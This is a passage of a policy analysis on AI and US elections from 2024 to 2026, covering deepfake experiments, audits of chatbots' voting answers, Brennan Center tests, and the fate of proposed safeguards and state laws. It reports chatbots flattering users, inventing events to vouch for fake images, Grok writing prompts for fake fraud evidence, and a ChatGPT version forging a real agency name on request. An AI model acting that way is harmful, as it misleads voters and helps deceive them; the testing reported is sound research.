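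Schiff and colleagues' result helps explain the incidents. Footage from several news organisations contradicted Trump's claim that AI had invented Harris's crowd in Detroit, and denial did worst against video in the experiment. The Gabonese president's opponents refused to believe his video, which seems to contradict the result, but months of official secrecy had made them suspicious. Video may lose its advantage over time, since that advantage presumably depends on people thinking video is hard to fake. The participants formed that belief before the general public could make convincing AI video, and a repeat of the experiment today might well come out differently.

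Schiff and colleagues found that the false denials did not reduce trust in the media generally, but an older British experiment is less reassuring. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions did not fool more people than the version that revealed the trick, but they left more people unsure what to believe, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less. A survey using a single video is weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure, so the half of the seventh warning about a broader loss of trust remains mostly untested.

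### Chatbots as a source of voting information

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a January 2024 test by the AI Democracy Projects, the news organisation's collaboration with researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study. More than 40 election officials and AI experts tested five leading models on 26 questions that a voter might ask. A majority of the raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Google's Gemini answered a question about voting in a mostly Black part of Philadelphia by stating that no precinct existed for that zip code. Four models answered that registration in Nevada closes weeks before an election, when voters there can register on the day.

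The sample was small. The testers also reached the models through developer interfaces rather than the apps voters use, and Meta called the results "meaningless" for that reason. In a later round of tests by the same group, reported in Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, 43% of English answers and 52% of Spanish ones contained inaccurate information.

AI answers to voting questions were much more accurate by 2026 than in 2024, although the comparison is loose because the questions and raters were different. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on voter eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting. Accuracy was mostly about 92% to 95%, and it was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The most likely reason for the improvement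 is that current chatbots can look up a county's website, whereas the models of early 2024 often answered from old training data, which could list polling places that had since moved.

Other audits from the same year reported much lower scores. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, rated only 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish ones accurate and complete. In June they asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, chosen partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They also used a stricter standard, failing correct answers that left out a step if the omission could make a voter miss a deadline or be turned away. In total, 12% of English answers and 18% of Spanish ones were outdated or plainly wrong. If only those count as failures, the English score is 88%, not far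 from Greene's.

The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions about voting, and Meta's Muse Spark to 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. But de la Fuente and colleagues asked each model each question only once and had to test Meta's chatbot by hand in its consumer version, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

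Questions about political controversy produce more errors than questions about procedure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Length probably contributes to these errors, because a longer answer has more claims that could be wrong, and Proof News observed in 2024 that inaccurate answers were longer than accurate ones. Chatbots could limit the harm by directing people to official sources, but they referred voters to their state's election website in less than half of the nearly 1,000 answers that the States United Democracy Center collected in the fall of 2025 and the following winter.

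In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Among those users, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard, while 40% asked about registration, polling places or postal voting (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

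So about 3% of adults asked a chatbot how to vote. If each asked one question, and between 5% and 12% of the answers were wrong, two to four adults in every thousand got a wrong answer. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because people ask more than one question and the survey misses those who read an AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as a chatbot. About 60% of Americans say they read such summaries. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which the summaries handled foreign falsehoods worse than chatbots did. The sixth warning, that voters who use these tools will likely run into misinformation, is still fair for voters who ask several questions, though it fits 2024 much better than 2026.

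Pew found that another 40%, overlapping with the first, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Chatbots sometimes recommend candidates, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. The main reason for discounting the persuasion experiments is that a campaign has to draw voters into a conversation, but that doesn't apply to people who start one themselves. So far, few people do this. Bode and Groome write that in real chat logs analysed by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, users asked for political facts much more often than for judgements.

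### The Brennan Center's own tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested the tools it had warned about in 2023. Its researchers, posing as sympathisers, presented six chatbots with false claims about elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voting by noncitizens. All six rejected every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. Lawrence Norden, a vice president of the center, had expected the opposite, because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. "This really surprised me," he told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The chatbots flattered their users, for instance by praising their patriotism, but then corrected them.

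The details were less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an answer in which Anthropic's Claude correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. An error like Claude's gives a suspicious reader an excuse to dismiss the rest of the answer, though it won't keep anyone from voting.

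These rejections bear directly on the 2023 argument about recurring falsehoods in training data. Familiar falsehoods have often been rebutted too, as courts, officials and reporters have repeatedly done with the claims about voting machines. The pattern was already visible in early 2024, when half of all answers were inaccurate. The only question that every model answered to every rater's satisfaction was about the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. The same models failed on whether a Texas voter may wear a campaign hat to the polls, a subject far fewer people have written about.

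Training data may not be the whole explanation. Proof News suspected that the companies had added safeguards for that subject, and chatbots that search the web can find rebuttals that weren't in their training data. When someone asks a chatbot whether a story is true, repetition of the story seems to help those rebutting it at least as much as those spreading it. Norden expects future conspiracy theories to have the same themes, which would preserve this advantage. A new lie about a particular candidate or polling place would be harder for chatbots to rebut if no one had published a rebuttal yet.

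AI tools still illustrated stories that they rebutted in text. Every media tool the center tested produced at least some convincing false election content. The results included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. The familiarity of these themes may well help the tools produce such content, as the 2023 argument predicted, but the center did not compare them with unfamiliar themes.

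The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, sometimes about images they had made themselves, and some made up an event and said the picture showed it really happening. The center repeated the test in the autumn, after California had begun to require hidden labels in AI-made images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots didn't check for the labels. This weakens the good news about conspiracy theories, because someone who asks whether ballots are being stuffed will probably get a sound answer, but someone who uploads a fake photograph of it may be told that the photograph is real.

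In October the center also reran its image requests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, where in the spring it had sometimes made realistic fakes. Google's Gemini had regressed, producing more realistic images without a visible watermark, though an invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta AI produced a fake executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. With the midterms less than two weeks away, the other generators had changed little.

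## What became of the proposed safeguards

Panditharatne and Giansiracusa ended the 2023 analysis by proposing steps for federal agencies, companies and lawmakers to consider. They did not rank the proposals or estimate what any of them would achieve. By late 2026, many states had acted on some of the proposals, but Congress had not acted on any, and the federal government had withdrawn much of the help it gave election offices in 2024.

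| Proposal in 2023 | Action taken | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House: name a lead agency for AI in elections | President Biden's October 2023 order set up general coordination on AI | No lead agency; President Trump repealed the order in January 2025 |
| Cybersecurity agency: help election offices deal with deepfakes and machine-written text | Guidance and training before the 2024 election | Most of this support has ended |
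| Federal Election Commission: extend ad disclosure to paid influencers and paid promotion | A 2024 statement that an existing ban covers AI | No federal rule on deepfake ads |
| Federal research: detectors and anti-phishing tools for election offices | Few visible results for election offices | AI companies offer detectors of their own |
| AI developers: filters against election falsehoods, limits on mass production | Voluntary pledges in Munich, 2024 | Pledges expired; filters vary by company |
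| Social media companies: verify officials' accounts, label deepfakes, remove bots | Some labelling by Meta, Google and TikTok | Still voluntary in most respects |
| Congress: pass the Honest Ads Act and add disclosure of AI's role | Bill introduced | Not law |
| Lawmakers: require watermarks and digital signatures | California's AI Transparency Act, 2024 | In operation since 2 August 2026 |
| Lawmakers: limit the most harmful election fakes | Laws in 31 states, most of which require labels | Courts have blocked or limited several |
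| Lawmakers: make companies prove safety before release | The Brennan Center put more weight on liability in 2025 | No federal requirement |

### Federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, did much of what the analysis had asked for. In early 2024 it gave officials a risk analysis of how attackers might use generative AI against them, as Harris, Norden and colleagues (2024) note in *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats*. According to Panditharatne and colleagues, the agency also led thousands of security assessments and training sessions before that year's election, and the material included guidance on generative AI.

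Harris and colleagues wrote their guide after the Brennan Center helped Arizona's secretary of state run an exercise in December 2023. Officials from 14 of the state's 15 counties spent two days responding to simulated emergencies. They got phishing messages that seemed to come from the state's election security office, and a cloned voice told them to keep polling places open because of a nonexistent court order. By the second day, many were asking callers for credentials and checking claims in group chats with state officials and police.

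The guide mostly recommends ordinary security measures, such as turning on multifactor authentication, getting to know local reporters, and practising until the office can post a correction on every channel within 30 minutes. None of these requires anyone to recognise a deepfake, which is sensible because people and chatbots are bad at it. But the exercise can't show how well the measures work. If a team spent part of its budget on anti-phishing training, for example, the organisers removed the phishing attack from its scenario.

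Much of the federal support has since ended. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that election officials no longer get the training and free services CISA used to provide, and that the government has stopped supporting the centre through which officials shared information about threats. New money would not quickly restore this support. Many of the staff whom local officials knew have lost their jobs, and Norden said a lot of officials would now refuse federal help because they don't trust the government. States have taken over some of the work. Virtually every vote outside Louisiana also now leaves a paper record, a safeguard unrelated to AI.

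The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined in September 2024 to write new rules on AI in campaign ads. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly stops candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent, so it does little to stop outside groups from fabricating footage. The 2023 proposal on paid influencers had not succeeded either, and in February 2025 Panditharatne and colleagues were still asking for disclosure rules to cover people whom campaigns pay to spread AI-generated content.

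In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call, the FCC took the firmest federal step, which the analysis had not requested. It ruled that existing limits on "artificial or prerecorded voices" in robocalls cover AI voices, so political callers need consent before using one to call a mobile phone. Panditharatne and colleagues point out two gaps. Campaigns often assume a voter has consented if the voter gave them a phone number, and federal rules hardly restrict political robocalls to landlines, which people over 65 use more than others do. In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring specific consent for AI-generated calls, but it had not finished the rule six months later. Steve Kramer's fine over the Biden call was based on older rules against faking a caller ID, not on the February ruling, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly,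 Not by Banning Technology*.

The Brennan Center shifted its emphasis from detecting fakes to authenticating genuine documents. Its 2023 warning called for a federal push in the "arms race" between generators and detectors. That November, in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to senators, Norden (2023) asked CISA to try out tools that authenticate official election documents. Panditharatne and colleagues recommended the same in 2025. Marking genuine documents is probably the better option for a small county office, because a signature on a real notice still works however convincing the fakes become.

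### What the companies promised in Munich

On 16 February 2024, technology companies announced a joint agreement on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok were among the 27 that signed. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. Its definition excludes written text, so it leaves out most of the second and sixth warnings, which were about machine-written posts and chatbots' wrong answers.

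The signatories made eight commitments "through 2024". They would assess their models for risks, work toward attaching machine-readable marks to realistic AI content, and tell the public about their policies. They would also "seek to" detect deceptive content on their platforms and "appropriately address" it, a promise worded so loosely that it would be hard to break. The other commitments concerned research, cooperation between companies, contact with outside experts and public education.

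A year later, the center reviewed what the companies had reported in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It found that 85% had given some information to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to them in May 2024. Fewer than half had posted an update on the accord's website, and 12 of the 27 had answered the center's request for information. Google gave details, including its €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe those teams' work. The Clemson researchers found the network of automated accounts on X that year.

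The center accepted every company's claims without verifying them, because the accord set no measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to audit. The center's ratings therefore show how fully companies reported their efforts, which may have little to do with how well they protected voters.

By August 2026 Norden could no longer find the accord's website and told Hendrix that the agreement itself was "very hard to find", though the conference's own site has a copy. Norden had seen no recent reporting on the commitments and thought companies were no longer being held to them because the political climate had changed. The commitments ran only to the end of 2024, so companies were not breaking their word. Just Security, a law and policy journal, had urged companies to replace them with something more lasting.

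The center's 2026 tests found that the filters proposed in the 2023 analysis exist but are uneven. In one test, which relates directly to the proposal to make mass production harder, researchers asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for generating fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but xAI's Grok complied. Filters can also differ within one company. One version of ChatGPT refused to forge a Department of Homeland Security document and offered one from a "Department of Hypothetical Security" instead. A faster version then inserted the real name on request.

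Officials had to do much of the work of setting up verified accounts themselves. Harris and colleagues advised them to open accounts on all the major platforms, even ones they did not plan to use, link each account to their office's official website, and search regularly for impostors.

### Congress, the states and the courts

The Honest Ads Act, which would require "paid for" disclaimers on many more online political ads and public records of who bought them, never became law. As of June 2026, federal law did not regulate deepfake campaign ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that neither chamber of Congress had considered any bill on AI-generated images except in connection with sexual abuse.

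States moved much faster. Only five had laws on election deepfakes before 2024, and Montana became the 25th in the spring of 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 in June 2026. Of these, 28 require a disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even with one, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* puts Oregon in the second group as well.

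The laws offer less protection than their number might lead readers to expect. Louisiana's law excludes candidates for federal office, so it does not require a warning on a fabricated video of someone running for Congress. Maryland's applies only when there is actual or intended harm to a voter or a ballot petition, but it does not define harm. Many of the laws apply only in the last 90 days before an election.

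The main objection to such laws is free speech. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* that even lies generally have First Amendment protection, and political speech has more protection than any other kind. A federal court blocked California's AB 2839 in 2024 and struck it down in 2025. That law covered "materially deceptive" digital content from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, and let almost anyone who received such content sue. It also applied to parody. One video at issue in the case showed a cloned Kamala Harris criticizing her own record. Courts also blocked Hawaii's law in January 2026 and, after X sued, a second California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes.

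Panditharatne and colleagues had already proposed relying on labels, because courts give governments far more room to require disclosure than to ban speech. This is generally true of the case law, and Powers Gardner and Cleland agree. But in September 2026 a federal judge ruled that Montana could not stop a political action committee and a former legislator from using AI-generated ads, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. Montana's law required disclosure, according to Ambarian (2026) in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*. One trial court's decision does not mean the other 27 disclosure laws will be struck down, but it makes labels look more legally vulnerable than the Brennan Center had hoped.

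Powers Gardner and Cleland would avoid the problem by regulating conduct, whatever tool the deceiver uses. They think the law should punish people who lie about voting procedures or impersonate a candidate, and should require proof of intent. Such a law would treat a hired impersonator and a cloned voice alike, which fits the finding that most deceptive AI content in 2024 had a cheap equivalent made without AI. But existing laws of this kind have a poor record. Prosecutors could not convict Kramer under them, and in 2025 an appeals court overturned a well-known conviction for deceiving voters because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy. States that take this approach would need better laws than they have now.

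Federal politicians have also tried to override the states. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to challenge such laws, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. The order has not stopped legislatures from passing new ones. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present* counted 28 states with election deepfake laws in January 2026, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 in June. So far, private lawsuits over free speech have weakened these laws more than Congress or the president has.

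### California's hidden labels

California's AI Transparency Act is the closest thing to the watermarking mandate proposed in 2023. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026. Companies must embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce, but the Act doesn't cover text. The mark records the company, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Companies must also offer a free tool that reads their marks.

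Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes an amendment to the Act, in force since 30 September 2026. The amendment removed the threshold that had limited the Act to systems with more than a million monthly users, and dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. The marks must now be extremely difficult to remove and must follow, or work with, widely recognised industry standards. The standards requirement partly addresses Norden's complaint to Hendrix in August that one company's tool could not necessarily read another's marks.

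Early compliance was poor. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes its audit of 13 companies with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no public detector, and among those that had one, only one company's tool recognised all the images from its own generator. Of the chatbots the center tested, Norden named only Google's Gemini as reading the marks. Gemini also became better at spotting AI images and more careful about claiming to be sure.

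A hidden mark helps a voter only if some program reads it and displays the result. The analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee describes a three-step plan to mark AI content as fake, mark much real content as real, and then show those labels prominently online. During the 2026 midterms, California had begun only the first step.

Panditharatne and Giansiracusa had conceded that anyone could evade such a scheme by downloading an openly published model, stripping out its safeguards and running it unsupervised. They argued that rules for companies' own apps would still matter because huge numbers of people would go on using those apps. The deceptive operations that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 support this argument, since those operators could have used a downloadable model and evidently did not. But nobody knows how many others did. The amended Act requires a company to act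 within 72 hours if it knows that an identifiable licensee has altered a model so that it no longer complies, but it does not require the company to check for such changes.

### Would labels work?

If demand drives the spread of falsehoods, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, rules on making fakes can't do much. Experiments on labels partly support that view. The Kansas Press Association describes two, with 7,579 Americans, in which warnings on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the claims. Labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change how willing people were to share it.

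Labels can also do harm. In other research that the association cites, people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the information was accurate. This matters more as campaigns use AI in harmless ways, and it is part of a wider worry that constant warnings about fakes lead people to distrust everything.

The Brennan Center published two rather different assessments of the AI threat on the same day in February 2025. One was the mixed verdict on 2024 by Panditharatne and colleagues. In the other, a review of the Munich accord, the center called the threat "far from overstated". It accepted that there was no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing a major election, but argued that looking only at immediately measurable effects misses slower damage to the information people rely on. That may be true, but the same argument would justify almost any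 level of alarm.

Panditharatne and colleagues recommended campaigns, at an estimated cost of $126 million nationwide, to teach voters to look for official web addresses, verified accounts and signed documents. This is a better answer to the problem of distrust, because a voter who learns where to check has less reason to distrust everything than one who hears only that fakes are everywhere. Growing suspicion was useful in the Arizona exercise, too, because participants had someone they could ask.

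### What changed in the 2025 agenda

In 2023 the center suggested "limiting the creation and transmission of the most harmful" AI content without specifying which content it meant. The 2025 agenda is much more exact. Panditharatne and colleagues proposed labels as the general rule, for conventional photo and video editing as well as AI, and suggested an exemption for some satire. They reserved bans for a few cases. They would make it illegal, in the 60 days before an election, to knowingly spread fabricated or altered media that falsely shows faulty voting equipment, obstacles at polling places or election workers turning voters away, if the intent is to keep people from voting.

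A ban this narrow has a fair chance in court. According to Powers Gardner and Cleland, the court that struck down AB 2839 suggested that narrow rules on false statements about the mechanics of voting could survive. But the list does not clearly cover the New Hampshire robocall, which the agenda calls a prime example of the need for regulation. The fake Biden did not mention broken machines, closed polling places or obstructive officials. The center also supports a separate federal bill against lies about the time, place or manner of elections, which might cover the call's advice to save one's vote for November, though a defence lawyer would call that advice political opinion.

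Panditharatne and colleagues also asked lawmakers to consider banning fakes that show crimes in the casting or counting of votes. Such a ban looked more urgent by 2026, when Los Angeles County's registrar reported that people had used AI in the June primary to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. It is also riskier, because officials would be enforcing it against accusations about elections that they or their colleagues had run, and a citizen with real footage might hesitate to post it.

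The agenda's proposals for companies focus on liability. Developers should have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to voters, and it should be easier to sue those who don't. This is easier to defend than the 2023 idea of requiring proof of safety before release, because a court can examine a particular harm, but no test could establish that a general-purpose image generator is safe for elections. The center also took a stricter position on government chatbots, which it had wanted tightly regulated in 2023. It now advised agencies not to use generative AI to answer constituents' questions until accuracy improved.

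### Did any of it make 2024 milder?

Nobody can show that the proposed safeguards made a difference. California's hidden labels came two years too late, and the federal election bills never passed. Some states had deepfake laws in force, but Panditharatne and colleagues write that it is unclear how far states enforce their bans. Comparing states with and without such laws would reveal little, because there were few incidents and online fakes cross state lines.

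The effect of the company pledges is also hard to measure. Some filters and account removals surely stopped something, but the signatories published no common figures from before and after February 2024. There are also simpler explanations for a quiet year, such as campaigns' fear of a backlash and the ease of making fakes without AI. Spending on AI ads then rose sharply in 2026, when more states had laws, and most of those ads carried no disclosure. This suggests that the laws had not been holding campaigns back, although most of the laws allow AI ads that carry a label.

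The safeguards most likely to have helped are probably the least novel ones. CISA's training and the Arizona exercise prepared officials for impersonation and phishing. Kramer's fine may well have discouraged imitators, though it relied on rules older than the 2023 analysis. If the training worked, some attacks would have failed because of it, but nobody seems to have counted failed attacks.
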